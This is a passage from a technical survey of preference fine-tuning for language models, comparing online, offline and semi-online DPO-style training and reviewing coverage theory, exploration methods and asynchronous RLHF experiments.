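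It isn't obvious that fresh sampling should help under these conditions, because all of the proxy's information about preferences comes from the old pairs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent collects new rewards by acting in its environment.

Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy that moves further has had more chance to exploit errors in its training signal. They used the golden model to compare each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed strong policy. As the divergence grew, both methods first improved and then got worse. On all four datasets (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena), the online policy generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness.

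They also tried several learning rates, penalty weights and training lengths for the offline method but only one setting for the online method, although earlier work had tuned much of that setting on the summarisation task. The comparison accounts for KL divergence but not for the extra computation that fresh sampling needs, so it shows that fresh pairs give a better policy, but not that they do so with the same amount of computation.

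### Coverage, quality and order

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because it covers a wider range of responses. They saved every pair and label from an online run, then trained a new policy on them from the same starting point. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences between hardware runs. They then shuffled the pairs, which keeps all the responses and labels but means the policy trains on many responses when it would be unlikely to write them. On most tasks the shuffled pairs did little better than the ordinary offline dataset, but on the Chatbot Arena data they came close to the online result.

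Shuffling comes closest of these experiments to changing only how well the data matches the current policy. It doesn't test stale data alone, because the new policy also trains on responses from later in the original run, before it has learned to produce similar ones. Light shuffling did no visible harm, so the match doesn't have to be exact.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline training does worse because the old responses are not good enough. They sampled both responses in every pair from the final online policy and had the golden model label them. An offline policy trained on these strong responses barely improved on the starting model. In theory, the exact IPO solution should do at least as well as the policy that generated the data, provided it moves as far from the reference. Tang and colleagues suggest that the theory fails here because it assumes full coverage, which a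 real dataset lacks.

They then varied the authors of the two responses:

- The original dataset and the pairs with one response from the starting model and one from the online policy after 800 updates gave the best results, and neither was consistently ahead.
- Pairs from the online policy at 800 and 4,000 updates did worse, despite a clear contrast between the responses.
- Pairs with both responses from the policy at 4,000 updates also did worse, despite their high quality.

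Closeness to the starting model made the data useful. The original dataset was close because supervised fine-tuning had already taught the starting model to imitate both responses in each pair. The policy had not written these responses but plausibly could have, which is less likely with an arbitrary public dataset.

The gap doesn't depend on the contrast between preferred and rejected responses either. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that only makes the preferred response more likely, and online training still did better except on the Chatbot Arena data. But with this loss, training on the shuffled pairs worked about as well as training online, so coverage is a better explanation than order. Order may matter more for IPO because IPO also makes rejected responses less likely, which leads to the squeezing effect.

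### Better classifiers, worse generators

A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also classify preference pairs, by picking the response whose log-probability has risen more relative to the reference model. Tang and colleagues asked whether online training performs better because its separate preference model classifies pairs more accurately than the offline policy does. The preference models were indeed more accurate, classifying 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%.

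Among the offline policies, however, classification accuracy had little correlation with win rate. The online policies generated better responses than the offline ones, but their accuracy on the original pairs was just below 50%, no better than guessing.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reference gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Labellers slightly prefer A to B, and C is much worse than either. Compare two policies:

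| | A | B | C | Margin of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 10% | 1% | 89% | 2.30 |
| Second policy | 48% | 50% | 2% | −0.04 |

The first policy classifies the pair (A, B) correctly but usually writes C, while the second gets the pair slightly wrong but almost always writes a decent response. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't measure how much probability has shifted to C.

The likelihoods in the T5X experiments fit this account. Every method made the preferred responses in the original dataset less likely, and this likelihood displacement was largest in offline training.

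Online training has a different effect because the pairs keep changing. Once the policy has learned to separate the current responses, it starts to generate different ones, so it never trains on one set long enough to classify it well. Each update still moves probability between responses that the policy generates. But none of the policies, including the online ones, classified their own samples significantly better than chance. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that all of them were far from optimal.

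### Where the good responses lie

The benefit of fresh data also depends on how far the policy has to move. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, first tested this on a toy problem with a known reward, which rules out labelling errors. A prompt is a single token and a response is ten tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100. The reward is the average of the ten token scores. In one version the starting policy rarely uses the best tokens, and in the other the best tokens are close to the ones it uses most.

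During training, the policy repeatedly generated several responses and was updated to make the best ones more likely. All runs used the same total amount of data, but some drew small batches from a recently updated policy, while others drew large batches that became stale as training went through them. Fresher data gave faster learning in both versions of the experiment, but staleness slowed learning much less when the best tokens were already likely.

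Tajwar and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models when the reward was based on response length. They trained a reward model on preference pairs, then used it to train the policy with PPO and two other methods.

| Goal | Position of the best responses | Effect of fresher data |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible response | Unlikely under the starting policy | Faster learning, shorter responses |
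| Average length in the dataset (203) | Already likely | Little difference, occasional instability |
| Shortest possible response, with preference data skewed towards short responses | Unlikely under the starting policy | Faster learning, with a larger gap |

In the third case, the researchers shortened 95% of the responses in the reward model's preference data, so the data no longer resembled what the policy generated.

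The PPO runs drew between 64 and 256 responses at a time and trained on 64 per update, so the sampler received new weights at least every four updates. Even these very short delays slowed learning when the best responses were rare. DPO is not necessarily as sensitive to delay, and Lanchantin and colleagues examined this with much longer intervals.

Reusing responses for several updates was less harmful than training once on a large stale batch. PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, probably because it limits the influence of responses that have become too unlike the current policy. A simpler method without this limit improved with a second pass but got worse with many more.

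Tajwar and colleagues also tested the pattern on a more realistic task, training Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on instructions from the AlpacaFarm benchmark. They scored its responses with a model of human preferences, and fresher data again gave higher scores. They point out that preference labels usually favour responses much longer than those the starting model writes. If so, ordinary preference fine-tuning often resembles the cases in which fresh data helps.

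### The author or the age of a response

Guo and colleagues changed two things at once, because the old responses were both fixed in advance and from a source other than the model being trained. More recent work suggests that the source of the responses can matter when their age does not. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained two multilingual models, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages and sampled 64 responses per prompt in each language from the model they were about to train. A reward model scored the responses. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and the response whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the mean became the rejected one.

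DPO on these pairs mainly improved open-ended answers. With one judge model, the trained EuroLLM-9B had length-controlled win rates of 54% to 58% against its starting version across seven languages, and aya-3B had 56% to 66%. With a second judge, gains were smaller, and aya-3B did slightly worse than its starting version in Danish and English. On separate structured tasks, such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, DPO mostly changed scores by about a point or less.

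Zhang and colleagues report that training on the model's own responses helped, and that responses from outside the policy reduced the benefit. They found that online training, which collects new responses during training, was no better than offline training. Their main dataset, which they call on-policy, comes from the starting model, so it is stale after the first update.

That may reflect the length of training more than freshness in general. A run in one language makes a single pass over 20,000 pairs in batches of 64, or about 310 updates, and changes only a small set of added weights. The policy probably stays close enough to its starting point that the stored responses still resemble what it would write. By contrast, offline DPO in the PaLM 2 experiments began to deteriorate only after thousands of updates.

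### When the reward model goes out of date

Fresh responses still need accurate labels, and a reward model trained on old responses may score new ones poorly. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the proxy model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data. Guo and colleagues compared online DPO labeled by a fixed reward model with online DPO labeled by PaLM 2-L. The reward-model version won less than 30% of comparisons, although both versions trained on fresh responses.

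Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, studied what happens when new labels keep the reward model up to date. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for human raters, and the measure of success was the win rate against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. The experiment compared four ways of spending the labels:

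- In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the labelled pairs. The reward model trained on them first, and policy training came afterwards.
- In the periodic version, the latest policy wrote a new set of pairs after every 400 batches of 64, and both models then trained again from their starting points on all the data so far.
- In the online version, the current policy wrote each batch, and both models received small updates after it.
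- The fourth version added a measure of the reward model's uncertainty to online training and requested labels for the pairs it was least sure about.

All three alternatives did much better than the offline version with the same number of labels. The version with the uncertainty measure needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. Part of its advantage over plain online training comes from choosing informative pairs, so the tenfold reduction in labels isn't due to fresh data alone. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at one million labels, but they got this figure by extending fitted curves well beyond the data.

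In this experiment, "offline" means only that the reward model is trained on old labelled pairs. The policy still trains on responses it has just written, whereas in offline DPO it trains on old ones. The experiment therefore compares older and fresher data for the reward model.

The online versions also sample 16 responses per prompt and train on pairs with high and low estimated rewards, while the offline version uses random pairs. The online versions add a small positive amount to every training signal because performance eventually collapsed without it. Versions that updated the policy directly, without a reward model, did somewhat better than the offline method but fell well short of the main online one. The large savings in labels may therefore not carry over to DPO.

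### What each comparison changed

| Comparison | Policy | Source of the older responses | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues: online and offline | PaLM 2-XS | External | Labeller, number of distinct pairs |
| Tang and colleagues: online and offline | T5X, 770M to 11B | External, but imitated before training | Golden or proxy labels, number of distinct pairs |
| Tang and colleagues: original and shuffled order | T5X, 770M to 11B | Earlier and later versions from an online run | Tuning of the shuffled runs |
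| Tajwar and colleagues: small and large batches | Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm | Stale by a few updates | None intended |
| Zhang and colleagues: own and outside responses | EuroLLM-9B, aya-3B | External | Skill and style of the author |
| Asghari and colleagues: online and offline | Gemma 9B | Starting model, for the reward model's data | Update rule, choice of training pairs |

The most closely controlled comparisons show that matching the data to the current policy can help even when the labels and amount of data stay the same, but the size of the benefit varies with the task and the loss. The 59% to 71% win rates for PaLM 2-XS are a poor estimate of this benefit because they also reflect PaLM 2-L's labels.

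These results also come from fairly small models. The largest policy with a stated size has 11 billion parameters, though Google identifies the PaLM 2 models only by size names. When Tang and colleagues scaled their policies from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed considerably on two of three tasks. The gap with the ordinary offline dataset narrowed much more slowly, and they could not tell whether it would eventually close. Larger models may be limited more by the labeller. Guo and colleagues note that good responses are harder to tell apart, so it's unclear how much a stronger policy would gain from having its fresh responses compared.

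## Which source of responses learns fastest in theory?

Even when the choice of sampler doesn't change DPO's ideal solution, it affects how close training gets to that solution with a limited number of labels. Theorists measure this effect through coverage, and much of their disagreement about the best sampler comes from different assumptions about how rarely the starting policy generates good responses.

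### Coverage as a number

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The starting policy produces the good one once in 1,000 times and the poor one otherwise. The good one scores one point higher, so labellers prefer it 73% of the time. At $\tau=0.145$, the *target policy*, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, produces each response half the time.

A comparison is informative here only if it contains both responses. Two draws from the starting policy include both 0.2% of the time, while two draws from the target do so 50% of the time. The ratio of these rates, 250, is the *coverage coefficient* of the starting policy. A larger coefficient means worse coverage.

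To extend the idea to many responses, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, describe each response by a vector of features $\phi(x,y)$. Let $V(\mu)$ be the covariance matrix of these features when the sampler $\mu$ answers a given prompt, averaged over prompts. The coefficient is

$$C_{\mu\to\pi^*}=\min\{C : V(\pi^*)\preceq C\,V(\mu)\}.$$

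The symbol $\preceq$ means the target's variance is at most $C$ times the sampler's in every direction of the feature space. In the example, a single feature can mark the good response. This feature has variance $p(1-p)$ when the sampler writes that response with probability $p$, so the coefficient is $0.25/0.000999\approx250$, as before.

An older and simpler measure is the largest ratio $\pi^*(y)/\mu(y)$ over all responses, which is 500 here. For language models this ratio can be very large, because most long responses have negligible probability under any sampler. The feature version is never larger and can be much smaller. For example, if a sampler produces both polite and rude answers, comparing them gives information about politeness that also applies to polite answers it has never produced.

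### Why new rounds need fewer comparisons

Kim and colleagues first prove a limit on what any method can learn from $n$ pairs sampled from the starting policy. Let $R$ bound the parameter distance between the starting policy and the target, and let $C$ be the worst coefficient at that distance. In the worst case, the error in the learned parameters is at least proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$. Reducing the error to $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, with DPO or any other method. If another model wrote the pairs, that model's coefficient replaces $C$.

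Their version of on-policy DPO works in rounds. The current policy writes a batch of $n$ pairs, the labeller judges them, and the next policy minimises the DPO loss on that batch alone, always with the original reference policy. If the policy in round $k$ is within a distance $r_k$ of the target, then with high probability the next one is within

$$r_{k+1}^2 \lesssim \frac{A}{n}\,C(r_k),$$

where $C(r)$ is the worst coefficient at distance $r$ and $A$ collects the other factors. The coefficient is 1 at distance zero and at most $e^{2r}$ elsewhere. A policy closer to the target therefore provides better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative and brings the next policy closer still.

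The two-response example shows how quickly this can happen. The table assumes that each round uses 10,000 comparisons and that each estimate is off by one standard error, in the direction that makes the good response too rare. The error is in log-odds.

| Round | Sampler writes the good response | Mixed pairs | Error after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 20 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3% | 577 | 0.65 |
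| 3 | 34% | 4,508 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 44% | 4,933 | 0.22 |

Twenty mixed pairs give a poor estimate, but they are enough to make the good response 30 times as common in the next batch. Drawing all 40,000 comparisons from the starting policy would give only 80 mixed pairs and an error of 1.7. The resulting policy would write the good response 15% of the time, compared with 44% after four on-policy rounds and 50% for the target policy.

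The error of on-policy DPO generally falls by a constant factor per round (linear convergence) until the batch size limits further progress. In simplified form, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons with on-policy DPO and $C/\varepsilon^2$ with offline learning. For a coefficient $C$ of 1,000 and an error of 0.01, that is about 4,600 comparisons versus 10 million, ignoring constants.

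The first figure is too optimistic because it omits the second term of the full result. Even with perfect coverage, the last batch must be large enough to estimate the target precisely, so the on-policy total scales as the larger of $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$. Since $C\le e^{2R}$, $R$ must be at least 3.45 when $C$ is 1,000. The second term is then at least 119,000, so the saving is at most 84-fold. For smaller errors, both totals grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the saving stays near $C/R^2$.

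These figures compare only how the totals scale. The proof's upper bound also contains a constant of about 2,800 when $\tau R=1$, and further factors that grow with the number of features.

### What the guarantee assumes

The result for on-policy DPO depends on several conditions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The policies are *linear softmax* policies, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Training changes $\theta$ but not the features, and the target must belong to this family.
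- The labeller is exact, meaning that it prefers each response with its true probability. With any other labeller, the policy converges to that labeller's preferences.
- The target's responses vary in every direction of the feature space.
- Each batch is larger than a threshold proportional to $C$.

Unlike the model in the theory, a real network changes its features during training, and its loss has no single minimum that each round can find. The theory therefore leaves out the likelihood displacement and squeezing described earlier. The condition on the labeller also matters in practice, as Guo and colleagues' runs with weaker labellers showed.

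Below the batch threshold, the theorem no longer guarantees that a round brings the policy closer to the target or improves the next sampler's coverage. With 500 comparisons in the example, the first batch contains one mixed pair on average, and 37% of batches contain none. If a batch contains exactly one, the poor response wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the DPO fit makes the good response as rare as the parameter limit allows, so the next batch is even less likely to contain it. Further on-policy rounds do not reliably fix this, because each uses the sampler produced by the one before.

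Kim and colleagues call the method on-policy, but it is semi-online in the terms used here. The number of rounds grows only as $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, which is about six for the values above, so the proof supports refreshing the sampler a few times, with large batches. It gives no reason to refresh the sampler at every update.

The rounds need not be the same size either. Kim and colleagues show that if coverage worsens fast enough with distance, it is enough to start with a large batch, shrink the next ones and finish with one large batch. The first batch is large to overcome poor coverage, and the last is large to provide precision.

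### Testing the rounds on language models

Kim and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy DPO on the TL;DR summarisation task, using a Pythia policy of about a billion parameters and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model to label the pairs. The on-policy run collected new pairs in each of five rounds, while the off-policy run trained for five epochs on the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO kept improving, but off-policy DPO levelled off early and got worse after the first epoch.

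This comparison is cleaner than most because the starting model wrote the fixed pairs and the same reward model labelled them, so the off-policy data come from an earlier version of the model, not from an outside source. But the on-policy run had five times as many distinct labelled pairs. The result shows that new pairs help more than repeated passes over old ones. It doesn't test the theorem's claim that fresh pairs are better at an equal number of labels.

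They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with another reward model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| DPO, three epochs on the first round's pairs | 41.3% |
| DPO, one on-policy round | 39.8% |
| DPO, two on-policy rounds | 43.2% |
| DPO, three on-policy rounds | 45.4% |

The stale pairs produced about two thirds of the total gain. Off-policy DPO also scored slightly higher than three on-policy rounds on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (57.2% against 55.5%), and on a set of school science questions (65.6% against 64.5%). Fresh data helped most with the open-ended answers that the labeller judged.

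Refreshing the sampler is not a reason to change the reference policy too. REBEL, a method that fits the policy to differences between reward-model scores, uses the previous round's policy as its new reference. If every round finds the exact solution, the policy after $K$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{Kr/\tau}$. This has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty by $K$, so the policy eventually collapses onto the highest-scoring response. In the chat experiment, REBEL peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A variant that subtracts the reward the policy has already learned reached 44.1% in the fifth round, a small difference in the predicted direction.

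### Fixed pairs that cover what the policy misses

The lower bound applies to pairs from the starting policy, and better-chosen fixed data can avoid it. Kim and colleagues construct such data with *optimal experimental design*, a branch of statistics that chooses measurements to make the worst prediction as accurate as possible. Their sampler draws half its data from the current policy and half from a design distribution they compute before training.

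In the two-response example, the design would draw both responses equally often. If 5,000 of the first round's comparisons came from the design, about 2,500 would be mixed pairs, compared with 20 in a batch of 10,000 from the starting policy. The full method needs only two rounds, each with on the order of $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons for $d$ features, and the bound no longer depends on the coverage coefficient. The first round produces a policy with good coverage, and the second uses samples from that policy to improve accuracy where the target's responses vary.

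This is the clearest theoretical case for off-policy data, but the construction is far from practical. It requires solving a design problem over the possible responses to every prompt, and a language model has far too many to list. The paper's chat and summarisation experiments did not use it. An ideal design might also include strange responses that are informative only if the features stay fixed, as they do in the theory.

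A developer is more likely to have an existing dataset. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, combine such a dataset with online exploration. Each update uses all the pairs collected online so far and a sample of $\gamma$ pairs from the dataset. They call the number of feature directions that the dataset covers poorly $d_{\mathrm{hyb}}$. After $T$ new comparisons, and leaving out factors that depend on the range of the scores, the shortfall in the objective is at most of order

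$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,d_{\mathrm{hyb}}}{T}}.$$

Bose and colleagues' lower bounds for purely offline and purely online learning are both $\sqrt{d^2/n}$, for $n$ offline pairs or $n$ online rounds. If the dataset leaves 25 of 100 directions uncovered, the hybrid bound is half as large as the purely online bound for the same number of online comparisons. They conclude that combining the sources is provably better than either alone. However, the lower bounds describe the hardest problems, whereas the hybrid bound improves only when the dataset covers most directions. The hybrid bound also has a factor that grows exponentially with the range of scores.

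Old data can help even if it contains no response that the best policy would write, as long as its responses differ in ways that reveal what labellers value. Even bad responses can reveal this, leaving less for online exploration to learn. But giving the old data too much weight in training can hinder exploration, so $\gamma$ has to suit the number of online comparisons.

The experiment used a synthetic problem with 500 possible responses and 100 features. The 500 offline pairs came from the reference policy, and offline methods trained on them alone did poorly. The hybrid method got closer to the best policy than online methods did with the same total number of comparisons, counting the offline pairs.

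### When good responses never appear

Kim and colleagues' theorem begins with a batch large enough to include some good responses. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, examined what happens to online DPO when it collects one pair per round and the good response is very rare. They construct a problem with two responses in which, with constant probability, every policy falls short of the best objective value by at least 1/8 for up to

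$$\tfrac12\, e^{1/(8\tau)}$$

rounds. (They write $\beta$ for $\tau$.) That is about six rounds at $\tau=0.05$ and 134,000 at $\tau=0.01$. A weak penalty lets the target move far from the reference, so the best policy can depend on a response that the reference almost never writes. Online sampling does not help until that response appears.

The same argument applies to iterative and offline DPO. It does not contradict Kim and colleagues, because these runs lack the initial batch that their theorem requires. Once the good response starts to appear, on-policy rounds can improve coverage quickly.

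Their algorithm, XPO, changes both the sampler and the loss. The current policy writes one response in each pair and the reference policy writes the other, $\tilde y$. Training then minimises

$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)+\sum_i L_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{(i)}$$

over all the pairs collected so far, most of which are stale. The first term rewards the policy for making the reference's responses less likely. In the two-response example, almost all of those are the poor response, so the policy shifts probability to the good one before it has evidence that it is better. If the rare response had turned out to be worse, the comparisons would have pushed its probability back down.

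Xie and colleagues state that drawing both responses from the current policy can make the algorithm explore too little, even when the reference policy has good coverage. One likely reason is that once the current policy has settled on one kind of response, most comparisons are between responses of that kind. Their theory allows the second response to come from the reference policy, any other fixed policy, or an equal mixture of all policies so far.

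The number of comparisons XPO needs depends on how well the *best possible* sampler could cover all the candidate policies, whether or not the reference covers them. The coefficient that measures this coverage is at most 2 when there are only two possible responses, because a sampler can produce each one half the time. The bound on the number of comparisons still grows exponentially with the range of scores, and XPO's extra term makes the loss harder to minimise, especially at small $\tau$.

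### When the second response is too weak

A fixed second sampler causes another problem once the policy has improved. Suppose two new responses score 6 and 7 points higher than an old one, so they beat it 99.75% and 99.91% of the time. Each needs about 1,400 comparisons with the old response before the difference between their win rates equals one standard error. If the two new responses are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, so about four comparisons are enough.

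*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the reason earlier bounds grow exponentially with the range of scores. The paper's basic algorithm, POPO, also draws one response from the current policy and one from a separate sampler. POPO's exploration bonus favours policies predicted to beat that sampler, so it uses preference probabilities and does not use scores directly.

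The full version, SE-POPO, starts with the reference policy as the second sampler. At the end of each training interval, it replaces the second sampler with an equal mixture of the policies from that interval. Each interval can improve the policy by a constant amount even when the second sampler is weak, so the number of intervals only has to match the range of scores. The required number of comparisons grows as the seventh power of that range. For a range of 10, this factor is $10^7$, while the exponential factor in XPO's bound is $e^{40}$, or about $2\times10^{17}$. Both are upper bounds, so the difference in practice may not be this large.

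SE-POPO gives a specific theoretical reason to use older generations. It draws the second response from an older, averaged sampler, which keeps the opponent stable within an interval but recent enough to remain competitive. The experiments compared SE-POPO with two other methods over three rounds, starting from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model.

| Method | Win rate on new prompts, judged by the training reward model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Average response length |
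|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 36.1% | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2% | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 40.1% | 2,358 |

SE-POPO's gains are less than a point when measured by the reward model used in training and up to four points on AlpacaEval 2. They come from the bonus and the sampler together. The implementation drops one part of the bonus for speed.

Chen and colleagues tested the choice of sampler separately in a smaller experiment with ordinary iterative DPO. When the latest policy wrote both responses, the trained model beat the starting model in 91.2% of comparisons after three rounds. When the starting model wrote one of the two, this fell to 89.4%. After two rounds the difference was only 0.1 points. One would expect the gap to grow if the starting model's responses became less useful as the policy improved. The results also suggest that using XPO's sampler without its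 exploration term may do slight harm.

### Sampling on both sides of the current policy

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) starts from a mismatch between the DPO loss and the objective it is supposed to optimise. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the scores DPO implicitly gives the two responses in a pair, and $\Delta^*$ the true difference. The gradient of the true objective depends on $\Delta^*-\Delta$, while the DPO gradient depends on $\sigma(\Delta^*)-\sigma(\Delta)$. The sigmoid is flat for large differences, so errors on those pairs have too little influence on the DPO gradient.

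Their theoretical sampler corrects this by using two altered versions of the current policy:

$$\pi^+\propto\pi^{1+\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-\tau},\qquad \pi^-\propto\pi^{1-\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\tau}.$$

The first altered policy moves further in the direction training has already taken. The second moves part of the way back to the reference and has the same form as the mixture in Nash-MD. Some pairs contain one response from each altered policy, and the others contain two responses from the current policy.

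For a given prompt, this scales how often a pair appears in proportion to $2+e^{\Delta}+e^{-\Delta}$, the reciprocal of the sigmoid's slope at $\Delta$. A pair with an implied difference of 2 points gets 2.4 times the relative weight of a pair with no difference. For small errors, $\sigma(\Delta^*)-\sigma(\Delta)$ is roughly the slope times $\Delta^*-\Delta$, so the weighting cancels the slope. The DPO gradient then points in the same direction as the gradient of the true objective, apart from a second-order error.

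Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a simplified version of this sampler, using a reward model instead of human labellers. They report that it achieved higher rewards at a lower KL divergence than the other samplers they tested, and that it reduced annotation and computing costs by over 40% in iterative DPO.

PILAF addresses a different problem from XPO. It makes better use of comparisons between responses the policy already writes, but its small adjustments won't quickly find one it almost never writes. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so PILAF's two altered policies equal it too, and the first batch in the two-response example would still contain only 20 mixed pairs.

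### Is ordinary sampling enough after all?

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the KL penalty makes an exploration bonus unnecessary. Their algorithm fits a preference model to all the comparisons so far and uses the optimal policy under that fit, without favouring uncertain responses. They prove that its *regret*, the total shortfall in the objective over $T$ rounds, grows only as $\log T$. The result holds for the Bradley-Terry model and for general preferences that no score can describe.

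The proof relies on the penalty keeping every policy that could be optimal close to the reference. If scores lie between 0 and 1, such a policy gives each response a probability within a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$ of its reference probability. A response that is common in the target therefore cannot be arbitrarily rare in the reference. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such limit, because the best policy may always choose an action that the starting policy never takes.

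This seems to conflict with the example from Xie and colleagues, in which online DPO fails for exponentially many rounds. Both analyses have a KL penalty and assume that the model class contains the right answer, but they treat $\tau$ differently. Wu and colleagues hold it fixed and ask how regret grows with $T$, which leaves a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$ in their bound. Xie and colleagues want a guarantee that remains useful as $\tau$ becomes small, so they don't accept that factor.

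| $\tau$ | Rounds for which online DPO can fail | Factor in the greedy bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | $5\times10^{8}$ |
| 0.02 | 259 | $5\times10^{21}$ |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | $3\times10^{43}$ |

The two results therefore appear compatible. Greedy sampling eventually works for a fixed penalty, but the theorem doesn't rule out it taking impractically long when the penalty is weak. In the simulations, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than methods with an exploration bonus. But these simulations had six possible responses and $\tau=1$, where the reference covers every candidate policy to within a factor of 2.7, so they don't test the cases that motivated XPO.

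The greedy method is also only partly on-policy here, because the current policy generates the first response and the reference policy generates the second, as in XPO. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed dataset, with a bound that includes a coefficient for how well the dataset covers the reference policy and another factor exponential in $1/\tau$. Their work is therefore an argument against exploration bonuses, but it provides no evidence that both responses should come from the current policy.

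According to Kim and colleagues, standard implementations set $\tau$ between 0.01 and 0.1, where these bounds range from mild to useless. Which of them describes a real run depends on how often the starting model writes good responses, which $\tau$ alone doesn't determine. Developers can estimate this rate by sampling many responses per prompt and counting the good ones. In the Llama-3-8B comparison, iterative DPO came within a point of both exploration methods when the training reward model was the judge, so good responses were probably not that rare on those prompts. A hard mathematics problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts is closer to the example from Xie and colleagues. For such a problem, a correct solution from another source could save thousands of samples.

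## How old can a model's own responses be before training suffers?

A policy's responses are typical of it when generated, and they become less typical only as fast as training changes the policy. Developers accept this staleness mainly to save time. In *asynchronous training*, one set of processors generates responses with slightly old weights while another set trains on the previous batch.

| Time slot | Generating processors | Training processors | Age of the training batch |
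|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write batch A with weights $W_0$ | Wait | – |
| 2 | Write batch B with $W_0$ | Train on A, $W_0 \to W_1$ | 0 updates |
| 3 | Write batch C with $W_1$ | Train on B, $W_1 \to W_2$ | 1 update |
| 4 | Write batch D with $W_2$ | Train on C, $W_2 \to W_3$ | 1 update |

From the third slot onwards, every update uses responses from weights that are one update old. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) took this schedule from Cleanba, an existing framework for asynchronous reinforcement learning, and applied it to preference fine-tuning in *Asynchronous RLHF*. Running generation and training on separate processors also lets each use software built for it. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they found that vLLM, a library for running models, generated text 12 times faster than the most popular training library.

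A synchronous update takes the generation time plus the training time, whereas an asynchronous one takes the longer of the two plus some overhead. In one run, generation took 12.2 seconds and training 12.8, and a full synchronous update took 25.5 seconds. Perfect overlap would have cut this to 12.9 seconds. The asynchronous update took 15.1 seconds because generation and training have to exchange weights and responses, and Python threads block each other. Overlapping can at most halve the time, and it saves little when one step is much slower than the other.

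### Varying the lag on purpose

To test lags longer than one update, Noukhovitch and colleagues had the current policy generate enough responses for $N$ updates, trained on them in order, and only then refreshed the sampler. Their $N$ is the synchronisation interval $s$. The first update in each cycle is on-policy and the last uses responses that are $N-1$ updates old, so the average lag is $(N-1)/2$.

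The experiments trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy on the TL;DR summarisation task. A 6.7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human opinion, and a smaller reward model, trained on its labels, was used to train the policy. Every run made 256 updates of 512 samples each, so the age of the responses varied between runs but their number did not. At $N=64$, the policy generated responses only four times.

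With PPO, the win rate against human-written summaries fell as $N$ grew, although $N=1$ and $N=2$ gave similar results. The PPO runs for all values of $N$ followed roughly the same curve of win rate against estimated KL divergence from the starting model, but runs with larger $N$ had moved less far along it. Longer training might therefore recover some of the lost win rate, at least for PPO.

Online DPO tolerated lag best. PPO was strongest at $N=1$ but lost much of its advantage as the data aged, and so did RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which compares each response's reward with those of the other samples for the same prompt. At $N=64$, only online DPO still learned a reasonable amount. To check whether this came from sampling two responses per prompt, the experiments also included supervised fine-tuning on the better of two samples, which did not hold up under lag either.

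Larger policies were more tolerant of lag. The 410-million-parameter policy ended far from the best combination of win rate and divergence at $N=16$ and $N=32$, while the 2.8-billion-parameter policy ended close to it even at $N=64$. A larger reward model reduced the divergence needed for a given win rate but did not make training more tolerant of lag. Similarly to the policy size result, Tang and colleagues found that shuffling the data from an online run harmed larger policies less. Both experiments used short tasks and models that are small by current standards, so they give little indication of how far the trend continues.

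### Full asynchronous runs

Noukhovitch and colleagues then compared synchronous training with actual asynchronous training at a lag of one update. They used GPT-4o to judge the chatbots' answers against human-written ones, and scored GSM8K by the percentage of correct answers.

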